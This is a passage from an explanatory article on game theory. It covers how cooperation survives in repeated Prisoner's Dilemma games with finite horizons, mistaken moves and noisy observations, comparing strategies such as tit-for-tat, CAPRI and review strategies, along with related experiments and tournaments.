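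Tit-for-tat still scores no more than 1 point below its floor in such a game, but it now rewards a small amount of exploitation. Its opponent's best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 3N + 2 points while tit-for-tat gets 3N − 3. An agent could avoid this by defecting in the last round itself. But a similar opponent would then defect one round earlier, and an agent that kept trying to defect first would end up never cooperating. Accepting the 2-point reward for exploitation lets both players cooperate in every earlier round.

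*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player can stop cooperation from unravelling. Suppose Bob is selfish, but Ann thinks there is a small probability q that he always plays tit-for-tat. If Bob departs from tit-for-tat, Ann will know that he is selfish, and both will defect until the end. So Bob has a reason to imitate it.

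Ann has a reason to go along. She can cooperate until Bob defects and then defect for good. She loses at most 1 point this way, and she earns 2 extra points a round if Bob really plays tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, she can expect at least 2qn − 1 points more than from mutual defection. If Bob keeps imitating tit-for-tat, he can get within a few points of whatever Ann earns. When n is large, this is worth more to him than a single profitable defection.

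With the payoffs used here, their bound implies that neither player defects while more than 3 + 6/q rounds remain, in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. That threshold is 63 rounds at q = 10% and 603 at q = 1%, however long the game is. Kreps and colleagues call the bound loose. In one of their examples, Ann is certain that Bob plays tit-for-tat, and she would defect only in the last round, but the formula allows defection in the last ten.

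The doubt can be quite indirect. Even if Ann knows that Bob is selfish, cooperation can last until near the end as long as Bob isn't sure that she knows. But if each player suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, constant defection is an equilibrium as well as long cooperation. If only one player has this suspicion, constant defection is the only equilibrium.

Uncertainty about the end date can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

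Experiments with people fit these accounts better than they fit strict backward induction. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller) tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behavior well. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the game's parameters strongly affect how much people cooperate at first, whereas backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of these games.

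Cooperation may still decline as players adapt. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations that played the game for a fixed number of rounds and in which successful strategies spread. Exploiters eventually eliminated cooperation, but it could flourish for long periods first.

### Splitting one exchange into many

Two parties who will trade only once can turn the trade into a repeated game by splitting it into smaller exchanges. Suppose a seller can supply 100 units that cost 1 each to make and are worth 3 each to the buyer, at a price of 2 each. The seller risks losing 100 by shipping everything before payment, but never more than 1 by shipping one unit at a time and waiting for payment before shipping the next.

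*Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) examines trades between software agents with no outside authority to enforce them. Sandholm later built a planner that divides such exchanges into chunks, as part of eMediator, an electronic commerce server.

Smaller steps limit the loss, but they don't solve the problem of the last round. The buyer gains 2 by not paying for the final unit. A seller who foresees this won't ship it, which removes the buyer's reason to pay for the previous unit, and so on back to the start. A related limit applies in cryptography when two parties want to exchange signatures on a contract. Without a trusted third party, no protocol with a fixed number of steps can guarantee that either both get a signed contract or neither does.

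A small outside penalty for cheating can make the trade work. Suppose a buyer who cheats loses future business elsewhere worth 2 points. The buyer is then just willing to pay 2 for a final delivery of one unit. If it cheated on the delivery before that, it would also lose its gain of 1 on the final unit, so it will pay up to 3 there, enough for 1.5 units. Each earlier delivery can likewise be 1.5 times the size of the next, so ten deliveries are enough to trade all 100 units, with payments totaling 200.

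That schedule puts the largest deliveries first, which is dangerous if the seller doesn't know whether the penalty matters to this buyer. Starting small is safer with a stranger. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) studies people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma twice for a fixed total stake. In its model, people differ in how much they like to cooperate, and most are more willing if they expect the other player to cooperate. Earnings peak when the stakes in the second round are one and a half to two times those in the first, and the paper's experiment confirmed that starting small pays best.

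Starting too small is a mistake, though, because a selfish player loses little by cooperating when the stakes are low in order to exploit the other player when they rise. Early cooperation is then weaker evidence of good intentions. In the model, as more of the total stakes move to the second round, at least one player becomes more likely to defect in that round after both cooperated in the first.

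## Mistaken moves: forgiving errors without inviting exploitation

So far, players have always carried out the moves they intended. In practice, a payment fails or a program has a bug, and a player who meant to cooperate defects. This is an implementation error: both players see the actual move, but only the one who made it knows that it was a mistake. (A player can also misread the other's move, a problem for the next section.)

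Players can't observe each other's intentions, so a single accidental defection looks the same as a deliberate one. If the other player forgives it, an exploiter can defect on purpose and get the same leniency, but retaliating may ruin a relationship that both sides wanted. Murase and Baek see this as central to the conflict between partners and rivals, since a partner has to forgive accidents and a rival has to punish betrayals.

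### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Bob, each make a mistake in 1% of rounds. If Ann defects by accident, Bob copies her in the next round while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round, until the next mistake, about 50 rounds later on average. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until another mistake starts the alternation again.

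Each of these three patterns lasts equally long on average. Every mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to alternation, and a mistake during alternation is equally likely to lead to either of the others. The players therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, which gives each of them

(1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25.

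Two players who chose each move by tossing a coin would do equally well. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because it lengthens all three patterns by the same factor. Rarer mistakes help only if the game ends before the first few happen.

Tit-for-tat is still hard to exploit in all three senses, but it is no longer a good reply to itself. At a 1% error rate, a player who always cooperates averages about 2.96 per round against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat punishes each of that player's mistakes for only one round.

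### How much forgiveness is safe

Under Akin's conditions, generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a random share q of defections, is a partner only if q is below 1/3. This limit comes from two plans an opponent might try.

An opponent that defects once and then cooperates gains T − R = 2 points in the first round and, with probability 1 − q, loses R − S = 3 points to punishment in the next. It has no expected net gain if (1 − q)(R − S) is at least T − R, so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3. An opponent that defects in every round averages qT + (1 − q)P, which is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2. The safe limit is the smaller of the two, 1/3.

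At that level of forgiveness, two copies of the strategy recover quickly from a mistake. In each round that follows, whichever player was just betrayed has a one-in-three chance of forgiving, so the run of defections lasts three rounds on average, including the mistake. If 1% of moves are errors, each player averages about 2.97 points per round.

A constant defector, however, averages 7/3 against this agent, while the agent gets 2/3. The defector would have earned 3 by cooperating, so it gains nothing from exploitation, but the agent still falls below its payoff floor and behind its opponent. With q just under the limit, generous tit-for-tat is a partner but not a rival. A smaller q reduces the agent's loss without eliminating it, and prolongs the effects of mistakes. At q = 5%, the agent gets 0.95 against a constant defector, but each mistake between two copies disrupts cooperation for about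 20 rounds.

Forgiving by a fixed rule can reward exploitation. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it never punishes an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating. That opponent averages 4, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. An opponent can also gain an advantage without looking for a weakness. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) shows that win-stay, lose-shift can fall into a repeating four-round pattern against tit-for-two-tats. With the payoffs used here, tit-for-two-tats again averages 1.5 in that pattern, and its opponent averages 2.75.

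### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

A player that knows it has made a mistake can help repair the damage. Contrite tit-for-tat does this by keeping track of each player's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A defection is justified if the player is in good standing and the other is not, and contrite tit-for-tat defects only in that case.

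If Ann defects by accident, she loses her standing. In the next round she cooperates while Bob defects, and because his defection is justified, he keeps his standing. Ann's cooperation restores hers, and both cooperate from then on. Each earns 5 points over the two rounds with defections, one less than if both had cooperated.

Exploiters gain nothing from contrite tit-for-tat, because the strategy plays exactly like tit-for-tat while it is in good standing and accepts punishment only after its own mistakes. It therefore keeps tit-for-tat's payoff floor and parity. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that it is as good as tit-for-tat at invading populations of defectors, and that two contrite players recover from mistaken moves far better than two tit-for-tat players. Its weakness is that both players must agree on who is in good standing, and they may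 not if one of them misreads a move.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers equally fast and requires remembering only the last round. After Ann's accidental defection earns her 5, she defects again, while Bob switches to defection because he got 0. Both then get 1, so both switch to cooperation. But because the strategy cooperates after mutual defection, a constant defector can hold it to 0.5 a round. Win-stay, lose-shift gives up the payoff floor and parity, and it avoids rewarding exploitation only because T happens to be 5, which gives a constant defector an average of 3, the same as cooperating. If T were 5.5, the defector would average 3.25.

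| Strategy | Average with a copy when errors are rare | Payoff floor | Parity | No reward for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q just under 1/3 | Close to 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Close to 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Close to 3 | No | No | Only just |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Close to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

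### Searching for friendly rivals

Contrite tit-for-tat needs a record of standing in addition to the recent moves. Yi and colleagues, and later Murase and Baek, asked whether a strategy could do as well by looking only at the last few rounds. They set out the properties they wanted and searched for every strategy without random choices that had them. The search used three tests:

1. **Efficiency.** Two copies of the strategy approach full cooperation as errors become rare.
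2. **Defensibility.** No opponent can get ahead of the strategy again and again, whatever has happened so far.
3. **Distinguishability.** The strategy earns strictly more than an opponent who always cooperates.

A strategy that passes the first two tests is a friendly rival even when players make mistakes. The third test concerns evolving populations. If unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, their numbers can grow by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

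Defensibility can be checked even though an opponent might use endlessly many strategies, because a strategy with a short memory can distinguish only a limited number of histories. Murase and Baek mapped these histories, linking each one to those that could follow from either of the opponent's moves, and looked at every route that returns to its starting point. The strategy is defensible if it never cooperates alone more often than it defects alone along such a route. The test covers opponents with any length of memory, and its result doesn't depend on the exact payoffs as long as T is greater than S.

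| Rounds remembered | Possible strategies | Pass the first two tests | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 trillion | 4.3 trillion |

Efficiency and defensibility are fairly common on their own. With two rounds of memory, 7,639 strategies are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. With three rounds, about one strategy in 2.6 million has both properties.

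The rival conditions from the section on repeated play explain why remembering one round is not enough, even for strategies that choose at random. A rival never cooperates after mutual defection, and its p(CD) and p(DC) add up to at most 1. If two copies of a rival keep up mutual cooperation, they leave both mutual cooperation and mutual defection only by mistake, and at the same rate. A mistake in either state leads to a round in which only one of them defects. From there, both cooperate with probability p(CD) × p(DC), and both defect with probability (1 − p(CD)) × (1 − p(DC)). Because p(CD) and p(DC) add up to at most 1, the second probability is at least as large as the first, so in the long run the two copies defect together at least as often as they cooperate together.

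One of the four strategies with two rounds of memory is TFT-ATFT. It normally plays tit-for-tat, but after defecting by accident it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of the other player's last move. It switches back once both players have cooperated or the other player has defected twice in a row while TFT-ATFT cooperated. If Ann and Bob both use this strategy and Ann defects by mistake, her moves from that round on are D, D, C, C and Bob's are C, D, D, C, and then both keep cooperating.

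An opponent who knows this rule still can't exploit it. Yi and colleagues point out that the repair can start only after the player departs from its own strategy. The opponent can't trigger it at will, so whatever it does, it faces ordinary tit-for-tat.

### CAPRI's five rules

With three rounds of memory, Murase and Baek found a friendly rival that is easier to describe. They named it CAPRI after its five rules:

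1. **Cooperate** after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. **Accept** punishment after defecting by mistake, by continuing to cooperate.
3. **Punish** the other player with one defection if it breaks off mutual cooperation, then cooperate again if it has accepted the punishment.
4. **Recover** cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. **In** every other case, defect.

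Suppose Alice and Bob both use CAPRI and have been cooperating. In round 1, Bob defects by mistake. In round 2, Alice defects under the third rule and Bob cooperates under the second. In round 3 both cooperate, and the same two rules keep them cooperating until the mistake is more than three rounds old. Alice's payoffs in the first two rounds are 0 and 5, and Bob's are 5 and 0. No friendly rival can recover faster, because Alice must defect at least once to protect herself. If a second mistake occurs during the recovery, both players may end up defecting, but then a single accidental cooperation restores mutual cooperation.

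Now suppose that Bob defects on purpose, accepts his punishment as if he had made a mistake, and then defects again.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | D | C | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | C | D | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | D | D | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | D | D | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | D | C | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | C | C | 15 | 15 |

After round 3, the last three rounds no longer match any of the first four rules, so Alice defects until Bob cooperates alone in round 6. That erases his lead and triggers the fourth rule. Bob has earned 12 points in six rounds but could have earned 18 by cooperating. If he had kept defecting, both would have kept earning 1 point a round.

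The same attempt shows why CAPRI needs its third round of memory. Suppose Alice remembered only two rounds, in which she had defected and then cooperated while Bob had cooperated and then defected. She might have made a mistake and been punished for it, in which case she should cooperate. Or she might have punished Bob for an earlier defection, and he then defected again. If she cooperated in both cases, Bob could alternate between defecting and cooperating forever, averaging 3.25 to her 2. With a third round, she can see who defected first, which contrite tit-for-tat determines from its record of standing.

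### What friendly rivals still give up

CAPRI is cooperative in the narrow sense, with copies of itself, and unexploitable in all three senses. It is less reliable with other cooperative strategies. If a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against CAPRI, the tit-for-tat player's next moves don't follow the pattern of accepting punishment, and the two soon settle into mutual defection, which lasts until the CAPRI player cooperates by accident. When errors are rare, they spend about half their time cooperating and half defecting. Each averages about 2, which is less than tit-for-tat players get against each other.

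CAPRI also exploits players who always cooperate. If it defects against one by mistake, it cooperates on the next move. When the other player doesn't punish the mistake, CAPRI falls back on its fifth rule and defects from then on. The distinguishability test requires this kind of behavior, which protects a population against a build-up of unconditional cooperators but also means that CAPRI doesn't cooperate reliably with every willing partner.

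A simpler rule avoids exploiting such partners. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes cumulative reciprocity, or CURE, which defects only when the other player's defections exceed its own by more than some tolerance k. Occasional mistakes therefore don't trigger retaliation. Each extra unanswered defection puts the opponent another 5 points ahead, so apart from CURE's own mistakes, the opponent can never lead by more than 5(k + 1) points, which is negligible per round in a long enough game. The drawback is that unconditional cooperators do as well as CURE and can spread by chance in a CURE population, making it vulnerable to defectors.

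Zhang and colleagues propose a strategy called CORE to prevent this. CORE starts by defecting and cooperates only once a running count of rounds with matching moves reaches a threshold. It can exploit unconditional cooperators, but it gives up parity. With a threshold of three, an opponent can defect alongside CORE for three rounds, defect again when CORE cooperates, and repeat. The opponent then averages 2 per round, which is no better than it would get by cooperating, but CORE averages 0.75, which is below its floor.

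### Larger groups need longer memories

In a public-goods game, each of n players decides whether to put a token into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor between 1 and n and shared equally, so everyone gains if all contribute. But each player does better by keeping its own token. In a three-player game, Alice may see Bob defect and not know whether he is attacking the group or punishing Charlie for a mistake. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, report that a friendly rival must therefore remember at least n rounds.

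Their own solution, CAPRI-n, uses 2n − 1 rounds of memory for n players, or five rounds for three players. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ strategies even for three players with three rounds of memory, too many to check one by one, so they generalized CAPRI's rules instead. Players count how often each of them has defected since the last round in which everyone cooperated. Those who have defected most accept punishment, and the others defect until the counts are equal. If the counts differ too much, or if the last round of full cooperation is no longer in memory, everyone defects.

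This corrects up to n − 1 mistakes, but escaping full defection gets harder as the group grows, because n − 1 players must cooperate by accident in the same round. With a 1% error rate, that happens about once in 50 rounds for two players and about once in 3,400 for three.

### When friendly rivals spread

In Murase and Baek's first simulations, CAPRI competed against a limited set of strategies, those that react only to the opponent's last move, and it became the most common strategy under almost all the conditions they tried. Their 2023 simulations drew new strategies from all those possible with three rounds of memory. In a population where everyone plays everyone, friendly rivals then made up only about one player in a thousand. Large populations mostly adopted other cooperative strategies, and small ones adopted plain rivals. Being good at one of the two tasks was usually enough, and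 strategies that are good at only one are far more common.

The result changed when Murase and Baek divided the population into 1,000 groups of two. Players met only members of their own group but sometimes copied successful players from other groups. A strategy must earn a high payoff to be copied by another group, which favours cooperation, and it must not lose to the player already there to take over that group. Win-stay, lose-shift meets the first condition but not the second, because a player who always defects outscores it. Friendly rivals meet both conditions and came to dominate. Cooperation rose to nearly 100%, even when it brought little net benefit.

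Friendly rivals dominated only if random new strategies also appeared at least about once for every thousand times one group copied another. Otherwise, cooperative strategies without the same protection could replace friendly rivals by chance, since the two do equally well together. When new strategies appear often, some of them are rivals, which drive out the unprotected cooperators. The simulations therefore support friendly rivals in a fairly specific setting, where competition occurs both within and between small groups and new strategies appear frequently.

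### Tournaments with and without noise

A tournament measures a strategy's average performance against the strategies entered, not whether it meets these guarantees. A strategy can therefore win even if one that nobody entered could exploit it.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving 1980s code for all 63 entries and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's entry, which originally came third, won 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of alternating or mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile. The tournament had no mistaken moves to repair, so these additions helped little. Tit-for-tat also benefited because many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and designed programs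 that would cooperate with it.

When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's entry came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly below that average. The test was somewhat unfair, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, because many entrants would have included ways to correct errors if the rules had mentioned errors. The more elaborate old entries also did better in a modern field of 272 strategies when there were errors. The best of them ranked 16th without errors, fifth with 1% errors and third with 5%.

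In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested several repair strategies against the 63 entries with 1% noise. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) reports that generous and contrite tit-for-tat did well in that test and win-stay, lose-shift did poorly, which is consistent with how these strategies perform against defectors.

Hutter's own strategy, Longterm TFT, uses the error rate to judge whether defections are deliberate. It starts as tit-for-tat and counts how often the opponent defects after the agent has cooperated. It keeps cooperating as long as that count is less than two standard deviations above the number expected from accidents alone. With 5% errors, an opponent can hide about four deliberate defections in the first 100 such rounds, but only about 44 in the first 10,000. The share of defections that go unpunished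 this way shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

Hutter then let the agent switch to whatever response had the highest expected payoff against the opponent's observed behavior. This version outscored all earlier strategies against a field of 239, at every error rate from 0 to 10%. But it did badly against a copy of itself, because each copy learned to exploit the other's forgiveness, and both ended up defecting. Hutter fixed this by making the agent return to Longterm TFT if switching had lowered its payoff or if the opponent's average payoff exceeded 3. These rules lowered its tournament score only slightly, and it still beat the best earlier strategies.

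### How people respond to mistakes

People playing for money become much more lenient when they know that the other player may defect by accident. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 participants play repeated games that continued after each round with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player between 3 and 8, depending on the session. In most sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed the other player's.

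The table compares sessions in which cooperation gave the other player 8 points.

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation right after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperated overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was a mistake. Leniency also depended on the payoffs. With one move in eight reversed, players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time when cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium, and 32% of the time when it couldn't.

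Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which of 20 strategies best described each group's play. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. Tit-for-tat was fairly rare, and nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even in the sessions where it was an equilibrium. When cooperation gave 8 points and one move in eight was reversed, the largest estimated shares were 23% for always defect and 20% for tit-for-two-tats.

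Tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any of the sessions, because a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating does better against it than another tit-for-two-tats player does. Fudenberg and colleagues included this alternating strategy in their estimates and found no significant share of players using it. Leniency worked partly because few players tried to exploit it. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever a cooperative equilibrium existed. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one replication of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

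## Mistaken observations: when players disagree about what happened

Suppose a seller ships a parcel and the courier loses it. The seller believes it cooperated, but the buyer believes the seller cheated. This is a perception error, in which one player sees a different move from the one the other made.

After a mistaken move, both players still have the same record of the game, and strategies such as contrite tit-for-tat and CAPRI use that record to distinguish a punishment from an attack. A perception error leaves the players with different records, and neither knows it. If the buyer then withholds its next payment as punishment, the seller sees an unprovoked attack.

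### How one misread move spreads

Suppose Ann and Bob both use contrite tit-for-tat and always carry out the moves they intend. Both then always consider themselves in good standing, and a player in good standing plays exactly like tit-for-tat. If Bob misreads one of Ann's moves as a defection, he retaliates. Ann sees an unjustified defection and retaliates too, and they take turns defecting until one of them misreads another move. Contrition doesn't help, because neither thinks they have done anything wrong. In the long run they average 2.25 per round, the same as two tit-for-tat players who make mistaken moves.

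CAPRI does even worse. In the table, Alice and Bob both use it and have been cooperating. In round 1 both cooperate again, but Bob mistakenly sees Alice defect.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's reason | Bob's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| 2 | C | D | Mutual cooperation | Punishes the defection he saw |
| 3 | D | C | Punishes Bob's defection | Has finished punishing |
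| 4 | C | D | Has finished punishing | No cooperative rule applies |
| 5 onward | D | D | No cooperative rule applies | No cooperative rule applies |

By round 4, Bob has recorded Alice defecting, accepting her punishment and defecting again, as an exploiter would. A round later, Alice has recorded the same pattern from Bob. If one of them then cooperated by accident and both saw it, cooperation would resume. One more misreading isn't enough, because if Alice mistakes one of Bob's defections for cooperation, she cooperates in the next round but is defecting again by the time he responds a round later. They need two misreadings close together to recover, so when errors are rare they spend nearly all their time defecting.

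Generous tit-for-tat does much better because it forgives at random, regardless of who defected first. If two copies forgive a third of the defections they see and misread 1% of moves, each averages a payoff of about 2.98. But generous tit-for-tat still earns less than its payoff floor against a player who always defects. CAPRI avoids that loss by closely checking the history of moves, which works only if the other player has the same record of them.

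### Signals that everyone sees

Economists distinguish two kinds of imperfect observation. Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal, while under private monitoring, each player sees a signal that the others don't. *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* (Matsushima, 2002) compares two models of firms in a cartel. In the first, firms secretly choose how much to produce, and all see the market price. In the second, firms secretly choose their prices, and each sees only its own sales. A fall in the market price or in sales can mean either that a rival cheated or that demand was weak.

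A public signal can be wrong, but all the players see the same one, so they can coordinate their punishments. When the market price falls, for example, firms can start a price war together and end it together. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that the folk theorem still holds for patient players if there are ways of playing the game in which no deviation by one player changes the probabilities of the signals in the same way as a deviation by another. The players can then punish the likely culprit by shifting some of that player's future payoff to someone else, so little of it is lost.

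### When innocent players must be punished

Without that condition, players can lose some of the gains from cooperation however patient they are. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes two partners who choose how hard to work on a joint project and see only whether it succeeds. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to 1. Success adds 1 to each partner's payoff, and effort a subtracts 2.8a² from the payoff of the partner who makes it (the factor 2.8 is one of several values for which the paper's result holds).

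The partners do best together if each chooses an effort of about 0.36. The project then succeeds 71% of the time, and each partner's average payoff is 0.357. In a single round, though, a partner's effort lowers only its own payoff while the benefit is shared, so each chooses an effort of only 0.18 and averages 0.268.

Repetition allows the partners to punish failure. For a partner to choose 0.36 willingly, each failure must reduce its future payoff by 1 unit, in addition to the lost prize. But the project fails 29% of the time even when both partners work as agreed, so the punishments would reduce each partner's payoff by 0.286 per round. That would leave only 0.071, which is worse than not cooperating at all. Greater patience doesn't reduce this loss, because the punishment for each failure must still be 1 unit and failures are just as frequent.

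The partners can do slightly better by overworking. If each chooses 0.5, success is certain, so a failure proves that someone shirked, and innocent partners never suffer. But the extra effort is wasteful, and each partner averages 0.30. Radner and colleagues proved that no equilibrium gives the partners a higher average at any discount factor below 1, so repetition captures at most 36% of the possible gain.

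The loss arises because a failure is equally likely whichever partner shirked, so the partners can't punish the shirker and compensate the other. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the loss to strategies that depend only on the shared outcome. Each partner also knows how hard they worked, and strategies can use that private knowledge. If the partners can talk, choose from a limited number of effort levels and see at least as many outcomes as there are effort levels, they can generally get close to the efficient payoffs. This result doesn't cover the 1986 example, because that example allows any level of effort but has only two outcomes.

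### Why private signals defeat simple threats

With private signals, grim trigger stops working as a threat. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it and Alice sees a defection in round 1. If she is sure that Bob uses grim trigger, she knows that he cooperated and she misread his move. Punishing him would only destroy their cooperation, so she ignores what she saw. But Bob can predict this and defect in round 1 without being punished. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, point out that this problem remains however accurate the signals are, as long as they are private and imperfect.

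An earlier theorem by Hitoshi Matsushima shows that the problem is general. It applies when the players' errors are independent, the players never choose at random, and each player acts the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the other. Under these conditions, in every equilibrium of the repeated game, the players play an equilibrium of the single game in each round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means they always defect.

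One solution is to give players reason to believe that a defection they see is real. In Sekiguchi (2000), *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, each player secretly chooses at the start between grim trigger and constant defection. With the payoffs used here, 1% errors and a discount factor of about 0.515, the players must choose constant defection 5% of the time. If Alice sees a defection in round 1, the chance that Bob is a constant defector rises from 5% to 84%, so she has good reason to defect too. If she first sees a defection after several rounds of cooperation, it is about equally likely that she just misread Bob's move or that he is reacting to a move he misread earlier. That is still enough doubt for her to stop cooperating.

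Each player averages about 2.85 in this equilibrium. One misreading ends cooperation for good, but the loss is small because a game with this discount factor lasts about two rounds on average. Patient players can use the same method by dividing a long game into many separate ones. At a discount factor of 0.99, they could play 66 games in rotation and base their moves in each game only on that game's earlier rounds.

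Another solution is to make the other player's beliefs irrelevant. The section on repeated play described a strategy that fixes every opponent's average payoff at 3. With 1% misreadings, a slightly adjusted version fixes it at about 2.98. If both players use it, each averages about 2.98, and neither can gain by changing its behavior, whatever it thinks the other saw. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) calls such equilibria belief-free. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) used such strategies to prove the folk theorem for private signals, provided that the players are patient and the signals are accurate enough. But Ely, Hörner and Olszewski found that in most other games, belief-free equilibria can't produce all the payoffs in the folk theorem.

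These equilibria give an agent little protection, because an opponent who always defects still holds the adjusted strategy to about 0.5 per round and loses nothing by doing so. Heller proved in *Instability of belief-free equilibria* that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how opponents behave can undermine them. The strategies may also need to fit a particular discount factor. According to *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games*, by Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect in every round if errors are independent and a strategy must remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor.

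Jehiel and Samuelson suggest that people may cooperate because they reason more simply than these models assume. In their account, Alice looks at how other pairs played and sorts the situations by whether anyone had already defected. She finds that players usually cooperated when no one had defected and rarely did otherwise. She therefore expects Bob to cooperate unless she defects, which gives her a reason to cooperate. Her expectation is wrong, because Bob can't see her moves accurately enough to behave that way.

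### Judging many rounds together

A long record is much stronger evidence about the other player than a single apparent defection. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, used this fact to design review strategies for an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. The employer pays a fixed wage during a review phase and then counts the successes. If there are too few, both sides return to their uncooperative behavior for a fixed time before starting a new review. Otherwise, the new review starts immediately.

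In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can count apparent defections instead. If it misreads 5% of moves, it should see about five defections over 100 rounds with a player who always cooperates. If it allows up to ten, that player will exceed the limit about 1% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, it should see about 500 defections, and it can allow up to 550 with the same risk of a false accusation.

As with Hutter's Longterm TFT, a longer record leaves less room for exploitation. A player can hide deliberate defections in about 5% of the short review's rounds but only about 0.5% of the long one's, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Radner makes the margin grow slightly faster than the square root but more slowly than the number of rounds, so false alarms and hidden exploitation both become negligible as reviews get longer.

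Two honest players who review each other still lose some points. If a failed 100-round review leads to 100 rounds of mutual defection, they defect about 2% of the time and average about 2.96 points per round.

An agent that waits until the end of a review can lose much more against a constant defector. It would earn nothing for 10,000 rounds, when it could have guaranteed itself 1 per round. It can limit the loss by stopping once it has seen 551 defections, which takes about 580 rounds. Longterm TFT checks its count every round and would detect a constant defector within the first few. More frequent checks give more chances for a false alarm, but a false alarm only makes Longterm TFT return to tit-for-tat.

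Reviews can also weaken the incentive to work when players know their own score. A worker who has met the quota can stop working until the next review, and one who has fallen too far behind has no reason to keep trying. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the worker and making the penalty longer for a larger shortfall.

Private signals remove this problem if the players' errors are independent, because neither player can tell how its own review is going. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma in this setting without requiring accurate signals. Sugaya's 2012 paper gives an example in which a player sees a good signal on 60% of days if the other player cooperates and on 30% if the other player defects. One day's signal is weak evidence, but over a year the expected totals are about 219 and 110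 good signals, and chance almost never produces a difference that large.

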